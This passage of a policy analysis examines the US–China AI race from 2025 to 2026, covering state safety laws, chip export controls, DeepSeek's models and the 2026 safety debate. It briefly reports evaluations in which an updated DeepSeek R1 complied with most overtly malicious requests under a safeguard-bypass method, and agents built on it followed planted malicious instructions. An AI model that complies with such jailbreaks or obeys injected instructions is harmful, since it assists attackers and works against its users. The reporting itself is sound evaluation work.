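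R1's low cost complicates this calculation. Alexander's $25 million for testing is trivial beside a training run that costs billions, but it is more than four times the $5.87 million spent on the final training runs of V3 and R1 together. If small, efficient developers can reach the frontier, a fixed cost matters far more to them than to OpenAI. Whether such a rule would discourage an American DeepSeek depends on which developers it covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training V3 and R1 together took less than 4 per cent of that, so an American start-up could repeat DeepSeek's work without coming under either law.

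Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, expected much higher costs. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025), he examined official estimates for Californian privacy rules and for the rules that implemented Biden's AI order, and thought compliance could cost billions of dollars across the economy. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) put the cost of another Californian bill, AB 1018, at $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years. That bill concerned automated decisions in ordinary businesses, so the figure is weak evidence of the costs for developers of advanced models.

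Rinehart got the AB 1018 figure by asking four language models to estimate it. He used a similar method in AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* to estimate the hours a developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. He found that, for earlier bills, the models' estimates were often close to official figures for initial costs but higher for ongoing costs. Models can agree because they learned from similar texts, so their agreement is weak evidence for an estimate of costs that no company has yet had to pay.

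The Carnegie Endowment noted that leading companies already published some of what the bills would require, including the levels of risk they expected and how they planned to respond. For them, the added burden of a transparency law is that a voluntary document becomes compulsory. A company that published nothing would have to do more, which may be the purpose of the law.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules often speed up innovation. His evidence comes mostly from other industries. Companies that tested products in a "sandbox" run by the British financial regulator reached the market 40 per cent faster than usual, and a review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. But a sandbox gives selected companies help and special treatment, which a general duty to test models does not. One survey that Abiri presents as evidence on AI regulation asked investors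 about digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies. His examples show that regulation need not slow an industry, but they don't show how a given AI law would affect innovation.

He also gives an example that counts against his argument. By his account, the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most. He concludes that how governments regulate matters more than whether they do. This modest conclusion is enough to refute the claim that any safety rule would make America lose its lead.

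### The rules DeepSeek worked under

China already had binding rules for chatbots when Sacks dismissed the idea that it would restrict its AI companies. It had required companies to file details of certain recommendation algorithms with the government since March 2022. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect that August. Providers must register their algorithms, undergo a security assessment and keep their systems' answers in line with "core socialist values".

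Abiri, drawing on work by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, writes that these rules forced Baidu to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months until regulators finished their assessment. By Sacks's estimate, a delay that long would have used up the whole American lead. Abiri says most leading Chinese models later got approval within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised. Eleven companies had permission by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

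China's government had also softened the rules in response to industry. An earlier draft would have required a licence for every system and a guarantee from providers that its output was true, but officials dropped both requirements. The final rules cover only products offered to the public, so they can delay the launch of a chatbot more than the research behind it. The law professor Angela Zhang thinks China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

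China therefore does regulate AI, but its rules have a different purpose from American ones. They are largely about political control of what a chatbot says. DeepSeek had to censor R1, yet the model still readily gave dangerous answers in tests by several security companies. A developer can satisfy a censor without doing much to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon, which is the kind of harm SB 53 addresses. Sacks and Lehane had a better case about rules on that kind of harm than about regulation in general.

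DeepSeek's success is evidence against the idea that any regulation would keep a company from competing at the frontier. The company built R1 under China's compulsory registration and censorship rules, and its founder, Liang, had named chips as his main problem. Nobody knows how much faster DeepSeek would have been without the rules, but it still nearly caught up with companies that had no comparable rules to follow.

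### Fifty states and small companies

The most practical reply to critics of the China argument is that there could be too many different rules. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the DeepSeek hearing, warned that the country could end up with "50 different standards for what constitutes safe and trustworthy deployment". Each might be cheap to follow, but a company would have to study all of them, hire lawyers and perhaps change its product for different states. Following the strictest law everywhere can sometimes save work, but not if two laws contradict each other or each state requires its own reports. Hundreds of pending bills also make planning difficult, even if most of them fail.

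This is a strong argument for one national standard, but OpenAI's proposed federal programme was voluntary, and a moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal ones. A company worried only about conflicting rules should be content with a single strict one. Because OpenAI and Thierer didn't propose one, it is hard to tell how much they objected to conflicting state laws and how much to regulation itself.

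The laws on advanced models were also more alike than opponents had feared. New York's bill at first differed substantially from California's, but the legislature later amended the law to match, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest proposals had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had passed. However, two similar laws don't prove that all fifty states would pass similar ones, and the threat of preemption may have made states more cautious.

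Small companies had a separate complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so start-ups have little to fear from them. Colorado's law, by contrast, requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions about people to assess the systems every year, tell those affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks safety laws for large developers cost little, but he fears that Colorado's law will frighten small organisations away from AI altogether. He considers this a greater danger in the competition with China, because he expects China to do best at using AI in factories, schools and public services.

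His distinction weakens much of the rhetoric of 2025. Counts of 781 or 1,000 bills combined rules for a few rich developers with rules for everyone who uses AI. The burden on small firms was a good reason to object to laws like Colorado's, but a poor reason to grant Lehane's request to exempt OpenAI from laws on the security of its most advanced models.

### How much is a short lead worth?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the last premise most openly. Lawfare reports that when he ordered the military to integrate AI into its systems, he said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means that a system reliably does what its makers intend.) Vance made the same comparison when he warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who disagree, Altman and Amodei have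 both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building the most powerful AI first.

A serious argument supports such statements. Whoever reaches a decisive technology first may be able to defend against those who get it later, and many people would rather the United States had this advantage than China's government. But the argument holds only if the lead lasts long enough to be useful. Abiri argues that it doesn't, because ideas spread quickly through published research, open models, stolen secrets and engineers who change jobs. If China can catch up in a few months, the United States would be accepting lasting dangers for a brief advantage.

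R1 is one of Abiri's main examples. He compares its reported cost of $6 million with the roughly $100 million that he says American competitors spent, although he acknowledges that DeepSeek's total costs were probably much higher. Both sides relied on R1 and its misleading cost figure. Thierer took America's small lead to mean that the country could not risk delay, while Abiri took it to mean that moving fast gained it very little.

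The disagreement is about how much those few months matter. If the first company to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks gains a permanent advantage, even a month could matter enormously. But arriving a few months early is worth much less if AI spreads through the economy gradually, as electricity did. Some of Trump's advisers took the gradual view. Transformer quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as calling the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That view is hard to reconcile with the belief that a delay of days or weeks would be a disaster.

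Abiri's claims about the dangers of deregulation are less certain than he makes them sound. He expects unregulated competition to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. These dangers are plausible, but a law that merely requires companies to publish safety plans would prevent only some of them. A given rule should be judged by weighing the small delay it causes against the small reduction in risk it brings, but both sides often compared a Chinese victory with a catastrophe instead.

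Some safety rules could even help protect a lead. Alexander points out that SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. Chinese spies who stole a model's weights would save their country the entire cost of training it. He also argues that modest rules now would reduce the chance of an accident that frightens politicians into imposing much harsher ones.

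### Was China in the race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh questioned the argument's premise that China was racing at all. In his May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In an article for the business magazine The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AI with general human abilities was close, and that the government had not made it a national goal. The government wanted AI mainly to strengthen the economy, and they saw no sign of a huge state project to build such a system.

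*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar critique, which holds that the real race is between companies based mostly in the United States and that many people who promote the story of a race with China gain from it through investments or lighter regulation. Transformer's article makes the same argument, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that has close links to Anthropic.

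Abiri only partly agrees that the story is American. He finds a similar but narrower way of thinking in Beijing, where Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies and regulators later softened their rules to help companies. DeepSeek also complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument because, as Transformer acknowledges, its leaders have said they want to build AI with general human abilities, whatever the government wants.

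His evidence is strongest against the idea that Beijing is racing to build a single decisive technology. That idea makes a lead of a few months seem vital. His evidence is weaker against the commercial worry that Chinese companies will make better or cheaper models. They can do that without any plan for world dominance, and DeepSeek had come close by January 2025.

Talk of a race can also help start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to compete if it comes to believe American talk of a race. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

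## Chip controls after DeepSeek, April 2025 to December 2026

After R1, the Trump administration tightened the chip controls in April 2025, loosened them that summer and again in January 2026, and tightened them sharply in November 2026. Officials mostly explained the changes in terms of national security, trade or market share, but supporters and opponents of the controls both kept citing DeepSeek. The table shows what Chinese companies could legally obtain after each change.

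| From | H20 chips in China | H200 chips in China | Chips rented in other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | no licence needed | effectively barred | mostly unrestricted |
| April 2025 | licence needed | effectively barred | mostly unrestricted |
| July 2025 | licences promised | effectively barred | mostly unrestricted |
| January 2026 | licences case by case | licences case by case | mostly unrestricted |
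| November 2026 | licences case by case | licences case by case | licence needed for large amounts |

### The H20 and the Diffusion Framework

On 15 April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. According to its filing, officials were worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected the change to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Several defenders of the controls had asked for this restriction after R1 because the H20 is good at running reasoning models. The official reason predated R1, since the October 2022 rules had already restricted goods for Chinese supercomputers.

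On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Framework, two days before companies had to comply. The department said the Framework would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class. Industry and allied governments had protested against it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The department promised a replacement but gave few details. The Framework had been partly a response to Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and its withdrawal left them free to continue for another eighteen months.

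In July the administration reversed its decision on the H20. Nvidia announced that officials had assured it that they would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling such chips would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China.

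The H20 was just as useful in a supercomputer in July as it had been in April, so trade negotiations explain the reversal better than a new judgement about security. Lutnick's argument about dependence was at least a strategy, but it required China to cooperate. At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and then discouraged companies from buying it.

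Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made a similar argument in May. He called the controls a failure because they had given Chinese companies the drive and government support to develop faster, and he told investors that America wins when models such as DeepSeek's run best on American hardware. Moolenaar's House committee instead cited Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek as a reason for stricter controls.

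### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. He said this would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. The newsletter *The Chip of the Iceberg* (EMC², 2026) criticises the decision as a trade of AI chips for magnets.

The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China, and has more memory. It calculates about 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Defenders of the controls had expected their effect to grow as American chips improved and the performance limit stayed the same, but the administration raised the limit.

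The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials replaced a presumption that they would refuse licences with a decision on each application. They said they wanted to preserve the security benefits of American leadership in AI. The policy covers chips below a total processing performance of 21,000 (an H100 scores about 15,800) and below a limit on memory speed. An exporter has to show, among other things, that:

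- the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity needed for American chips;
- shipments of that chip to China will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory has tested the chips before export.

The first condition addresses an argument from the debate about R1, that every chip Nvidia did not sell to China went to an American company. Officials were willing to let Nvidia sell China only the chips that American buyers did not need. The second condition limits China to half the number American customers buy, with no fixed cap. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China could buy up to 500,000, nearly 250 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

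Under the rule, officials still applied a presumption of denial to licences for Chinese-owned companies in third countries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one in Malaysia.

### The order to remove DeepSeek from federal systems

In the annual defence law for 2026, Congress had already told the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to remove DeepSeek's AI from their devices. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a similar order requiring civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, though agencies could ask for exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order was dated 24 July, almost three months before its publication, and that its ban on purchases took effect immediately.

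The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the department acted under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and that the order does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that officials cited a risk to sensitive information. As with the earlier bans, that risk is a better reason to avoid DeepSeek's app than to avoid a copy of the model on American servers, but the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology.

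Chinese state media treated the order as an attempt to hold DeepSeek back. People's Daily Online's *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek's taillights* (2026), an editorial first published by the *Global Times*, argues that the ban had "done nothing to slow" Chinese models. It cites a new DeepSeek model that had ranked first among open models in a web development ranking. But officials had presented the order as a way to protect government data, and restricting what American agencies may buy could hardly have affected how fast DeepSeek's engineers worked.

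The editorial also compares R1's training cost of "roughly $6 million" with the hundreds of millions that it says OpenAI invested. Twenty-one months after the market fall, writers were still comparing the cost of one training run with a rival's larger budget. The editorial makes a better point about American software companies such as Snowflake and Vercel, which it says have built DeepSeek's technology into their products. A broad ban on such products would hurt American firms as well as DeepSeek.

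### Chips rented abroad

The largest tightening came on 15 November 2026, when the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to chips in data centres abroad. Three days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule was nearly ready. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia affair, a series of leaks that month about American computing power reaching Chinese customers. The party that had just won the midterm elections was also promising to scrutinise the administration's dealings with technology companies more closely.

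The rule's official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not mention DeepSeek. Officials wrote that companies from countries of concern could use rented chips to train and run models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. They called the rule a "logical extension" of the existing controls. A Chinese company already needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world, so it made little sense to let it rent them without one.

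According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. This suggests that the departments disagreed about how strict the controls should be, and that those who wanted stricter ones had gained influence.

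The rule took effect on 19 November and makes four main changes:

- Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, because officials see a high risk that the chips will be diverted. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.
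- Chip factories abroad have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer falls outside the controls.
- The Diffusion Framework, which nobody had ever enforced, formally ends.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" computing as 12 million points of total processing performance, in one data centre or several linked to work as one. That is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so a data centre renting out such a cluster would have almost three times the threshold amount of computing power. With 760 chips, V3's training would have taken about five months instead of two. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 ran on 512 chips and would have stayed below the threshold.

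A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to repeat DeepSeek's 2024 work, though more slowly, but it would struggle to rent enough to train a much larger model. It could also rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. This works poorly for training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but well for answering users' questions, which are easy to divide between sites. So the rule probably hinders training more than deployment.

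Existing services got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Officials decide each application individually, so the rule's effect will depend on how many licences they grant. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

### How DeepSeek's models compared

In early 2025, defenders of the controls predicted that DeepSeek would fall behind as American companies began to use newer chips. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published the first official test of this prediction on 30 September 2025. The test compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version of R1 and the newer V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

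The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and completed over 20 per cent more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Despite R1's reputation for being cheap, one American model matched DeepSeek's best at 35 per cent lower cost on average. The gap in safety was even larger. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

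Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". His department had an interest in that conclusion, but the results fit the history of the models. V3.1 was V3, the model DeepSeek had trained in 2024, with about 5 per cent more training text. American labs had meanwhile been training new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which was in the comparison. Either a shortage of chips or a preference for working on efficiency would explain this difference, but the evaluators did not investigate the cause.

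The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The training runs kept failing, so the company went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. If the report is accurate, China's push for self-reliance in chips slowed DeepSeek down that year.

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April 2026, sixteen months after V3, which had come only seven months after V2. The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and can take in a million tokens at once. Developers adopted it quickly, and by early June DeepSeek was handling nearly a fifth of the tokens processed through OpenRouter.

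Huawei and another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, also adopted V4, which is evidence that Chinese chips could by then run a large modern model. Their adoption does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, so it can't show whether a Chinese lab could keep pace using only chips it could obtain legally.

In January 2025, Sacks had put the American lead at three to six months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an industry newsletter, gives the same range for the period before November 2026 and thinks the new restrictions could extend it to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. The two articles appeared two days apart and may share a source. *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes Chinese labs as "creeping ever closer" to their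 American rivals before the restrictions.

These estimates are informal, and the size of the lead in months depends on which models and tests one compares. But they don't show the lead growing between January 2025 and the autumn of 2026, which is a poor result for people who expected the October 2023 rule to leave China further and further behind.

### How much computing China had

One explanation is that the 2023 rule was not keeping American chips out of China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total had ended up there. If each chip takes one to two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. SemiAnalysis had earlier estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund had about 50,000.

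The estimate counts against Amodei's prediction that China could hide a billion dollars' worth of chip purchases, but that ten billion or a hundred billion would be hard to hide. His own figure for DeepSeek's stock implies a price of $20,000 a chip, and at that price the diverted chips would have cost $15 billion to $30 billion. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate, because SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, based it on its own data.

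China's own production was smaller but growing. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, so Kessler's estimate may have been too low. A year later Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek was planning a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of a newer Huawei chip, though the plan did not show that Huawei could supply them. Even if each chip had only half the computing power of an H800, the centre would have nearly forty times the capacity of the cluster that trained V3.

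DeepSeek still seemed to be short of computing power at the end of 2026. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) cites reports from November of new limits on free users of its chatbot. The service cut off long conversations, which need more computing, and users noticed daily caps and a limit on message length. These limits are better evidence of a lasting shortage than the outages of January 2025, which followed a sudden rise in demand.

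The November rule alone cannot explain the limits, since existing rental services had until February to get a licence, though suppliers may have withdrawn early to be safe. DeepSeek also faced heavy demand, and companies everywhere ration free services. Still, the reports are consistent with statements by Liang, who named chips as his company's main problem in 2024 and reportedly told investors much the same in 2026.

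### Restrictions on distillation

Chinese developers could also save some computing power through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, against its terms of use. It attributed about 150,000 of them to DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the total and by far the smallest share of the three.

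By November the American labs and the government were acting together. Parekh writes that smuggled chips, rented chips and the output of American models had kept Chinese companies close to the frontier, and that Washington and the labs moved to block all three in the same month. He explains the small American lead by stressing China's continued access to American technology, whereas many people had concluded from R1 that the reason was clever engineering under scarcity.

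Both can be true, since a lab needs good engineers to make use of either chips or data. If Parekh is right about how much the access mattered, Chinese progress should slow noticeably in 2027. But distillation is hard to stop. A blocked customer can open new accounts or buy access through an intermediary, and people publish the output of American models across the web. Teaching a model a particular skill also takes far fewer exchanges than training a whole model.

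If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from losing chips and how much from losing training data, because both restrictions began together.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, estimates how different policies would affect American and Chinese computing power. It divides all the AI computing installed in the United States by all the computing available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

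In the first scenario, Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips from the large American cloud providers. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s. The table gives the American advantage in computing power in each scenario. The percentages show Chinese computing power as a share of American.

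| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 7 times (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

Under strict enforcement, the American advantage in computing in 2027 would be 12 times instead of 6. If the American total is about the same either way, about half the computing Chinese companies could otherwise expect to use that year would come from sources that strict enforcement would cut off. Under the transactional policy, the ratio would be slightly above 6, probably because Rhodium Group assumes that any coherent policy would first have to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals.

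American policy matters most in 2027, because China cannot build enough new factories by then to replace the lost chips. By 2030 Chinese production matters just as much. The range of 5 to 17 times represents a difference of only 14 percentage points, since Chinese computing power would be 20 per cent of the American total at one end and 6 per cent at the other. Under the transactional policy, fast growth in production adds a similar amount, about 13 points. The ratio changes more under strict enforcement because Chinese companies would start with so little.

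A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Huawei's, but production depends partly on controls on the chipmaking equipment and fast memory that Huawei and its manufacturing partner need. According to the AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, the United States was considering further curbs on both. If these curbs worked, they would make slow growth more likely, and with it the ratio of 17. EMC² warns that China is developing its own version of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, which would eventually make such curbs useless.

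The ratios are a rough guide to who can build better models. They leave out American companies' data centres abroad, and they count computing inside the United States that serves foreign customers or is unrelated to leading models. A country with a twelfth of the computing could still concentrate it in one laboratory. DeepSeek got unusually good results from a modest cluster in 2024.

Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two scenarios. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers to keep the administration from committing to either. This forecast fits the record since April 2025 quite well.

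### Do controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Defenders of the controls are right that limited access to chips held back Chinese companies. DeepSeek took more than twice as long to replace V3 as it had to replace V2, reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, and was limiting free users in late 2026. People went to great trouble and expense to smuggle Nvidia chips into China, which they probably would not have done if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful. A sixfold American advantage in computing power is also large.

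The evidence that controls held back the quality of Chinese models is weaker. By informal estimates, the American lead was about the same in autumn 2026 as when R1 appeared. It might have vanished without the controls, but defenders made the same claim in 2025, and it can't be proved. They can fairly add that the government never really tried the policy they wanted, since it allowed rentals, failed to stop smuggling and then approved a chip far better than the H20. But defenders had already blamed poor execution once, when a flaw in the 2022 rule allowed Nvidia to sell the H800. Any evaluation of the policy has to take into account that the government repeatedly leaves such gaps.

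Critics are right that the controls encouraged Chinese companies to find alternatives. Parekh points out that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI industry. AFP reports in Deccan Chronicle that experts expect the latest restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term and to give Beijing more reason to make its own.

But the events of 2025 count against the critics' proposal to sell China more chips. When the administration allowed H20 sales to China again, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, so the change did not persuade Beijing to accept dependence on American chips. Rhodium Group expects China to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy stays undecided. If Beijing wants its own chips whatever Washington does, stricter controls can speed up that effort only by making Chinese companies more willing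 to buy from Huawei. That effect may be real, because reluctant customers are a serious problem for a new chipmaker, but it is smaller than the critics suggest.

In Rhodium's figures, the benefit of strict enforcement depends heavily on the size of that effect. If Chinese production grew slowly under either policy, strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in 2030 from 5 times to 17 times. If it grew quickly under either, the advantage would rise from 3 times to 5 times. But if it grew quickly only because the controls were strict, the advantage would be 5 times under both policies. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a larger lead for a few years in the late 2020s, but a stronger Chinese competitor in chips afterwards.

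People who expect a few years' lead to be decisive would accept that exchange. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of tough controls hold this view because they think AI may soon build its own successors and give the leading country a lasting advantage. Huang belongs to the other camp, which sees such AI as one more step in gradual development and would rather keep selling chips to China.

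The record up to December 2026 better supports the claim that controls make computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies than the claim that they are the main cause of China's self-reliance. It gives little support to the claim that controls keep Chinese models far behind. Strict enforcement could change that, but the rule on remote access had been in force for only about two weeks when Rhodium published its scenarios.

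## Competition with China in the safety debate of 2026

In 2025, most people who cited competition with China in the debate about safety rules opposed the rules. In 2026, supporters began to cite it too. Some argued that the United States could slow its own AI development only if it used the chip controls to slow China's as well.

By April 2026 members of Congress were citing the race with China to support many different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, published that month, described Republicans using it to argue for faster permits, fewer environmental checks on mineral refineries and more coal for data centres. Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, used it to attack Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell chips to China. Blake Moore, a Republican, complained that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies lay behind it. Joe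 Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it to "unlock" policies such as preemption, which Congress ought to judge on their merits.

### The executive order of 2 June

In May 2026 the White House was preparing an order that invited AI developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed the ceremony. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), a news article on Senator Jim Banks' website. Mitchell writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called the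 president.

Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* gives the order's title as "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" and says that officials had cut the review period to 30 days. Companies can choose whether to take part and need no licence to release a model. The order also requires agencies to develop tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set up a clearinghouse for information about software weaknesses, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

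San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* reports that the White House insisted it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* nevertheless calls the order a fundamental change from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. In January 2025 Trump had revoked an order under which developers shared safety information with the government, but the new order asked them to share the models themselves. Trump signed it despite the argument about China, which had delayed it by twelve days and cut the review period by two-thirds.

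Later in June, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that even a six-day lead over China would matter. A country could use its newest model to find and fix weaknesses in its software before an enemy with a similar model exploited them. By this reasoning, 30 days of early access would strengthen American defences. It would also reduce the lead only slightly, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to develop the next one.

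The administration soon went beyond voluntary testing. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable, one of the leading American models. Two days later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told the White House that users might be able to get around its safeguards. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, then imposed export controls that forced the company to do so, according to Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*. Three weeks earlier, Trump had refused to endanger the American lead. The restrictions were brief. Jacob Helberg defended them in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), saying they were meant to protect infrastructure.

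### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Alibaba released a new model at about the same time. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had apparently shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, which surprised many people in Washington. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, and other 2026 estimates still put the lead at several months. But the impression of a sudden Chinese advance was much like that of January 2025.

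The policy debate that followed differed from the one after R1. Chow lists three questions that officials and analysts were asking: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. The first two are about new restrictions, and none is about removing safety rules. After R1, Sacks and Ted Cruz had blamed Biden's policies for China's progress. By July 2026 Trump had been in charge of AI policy for eighteen months, so Republicans could hardly blame Biden for K3.

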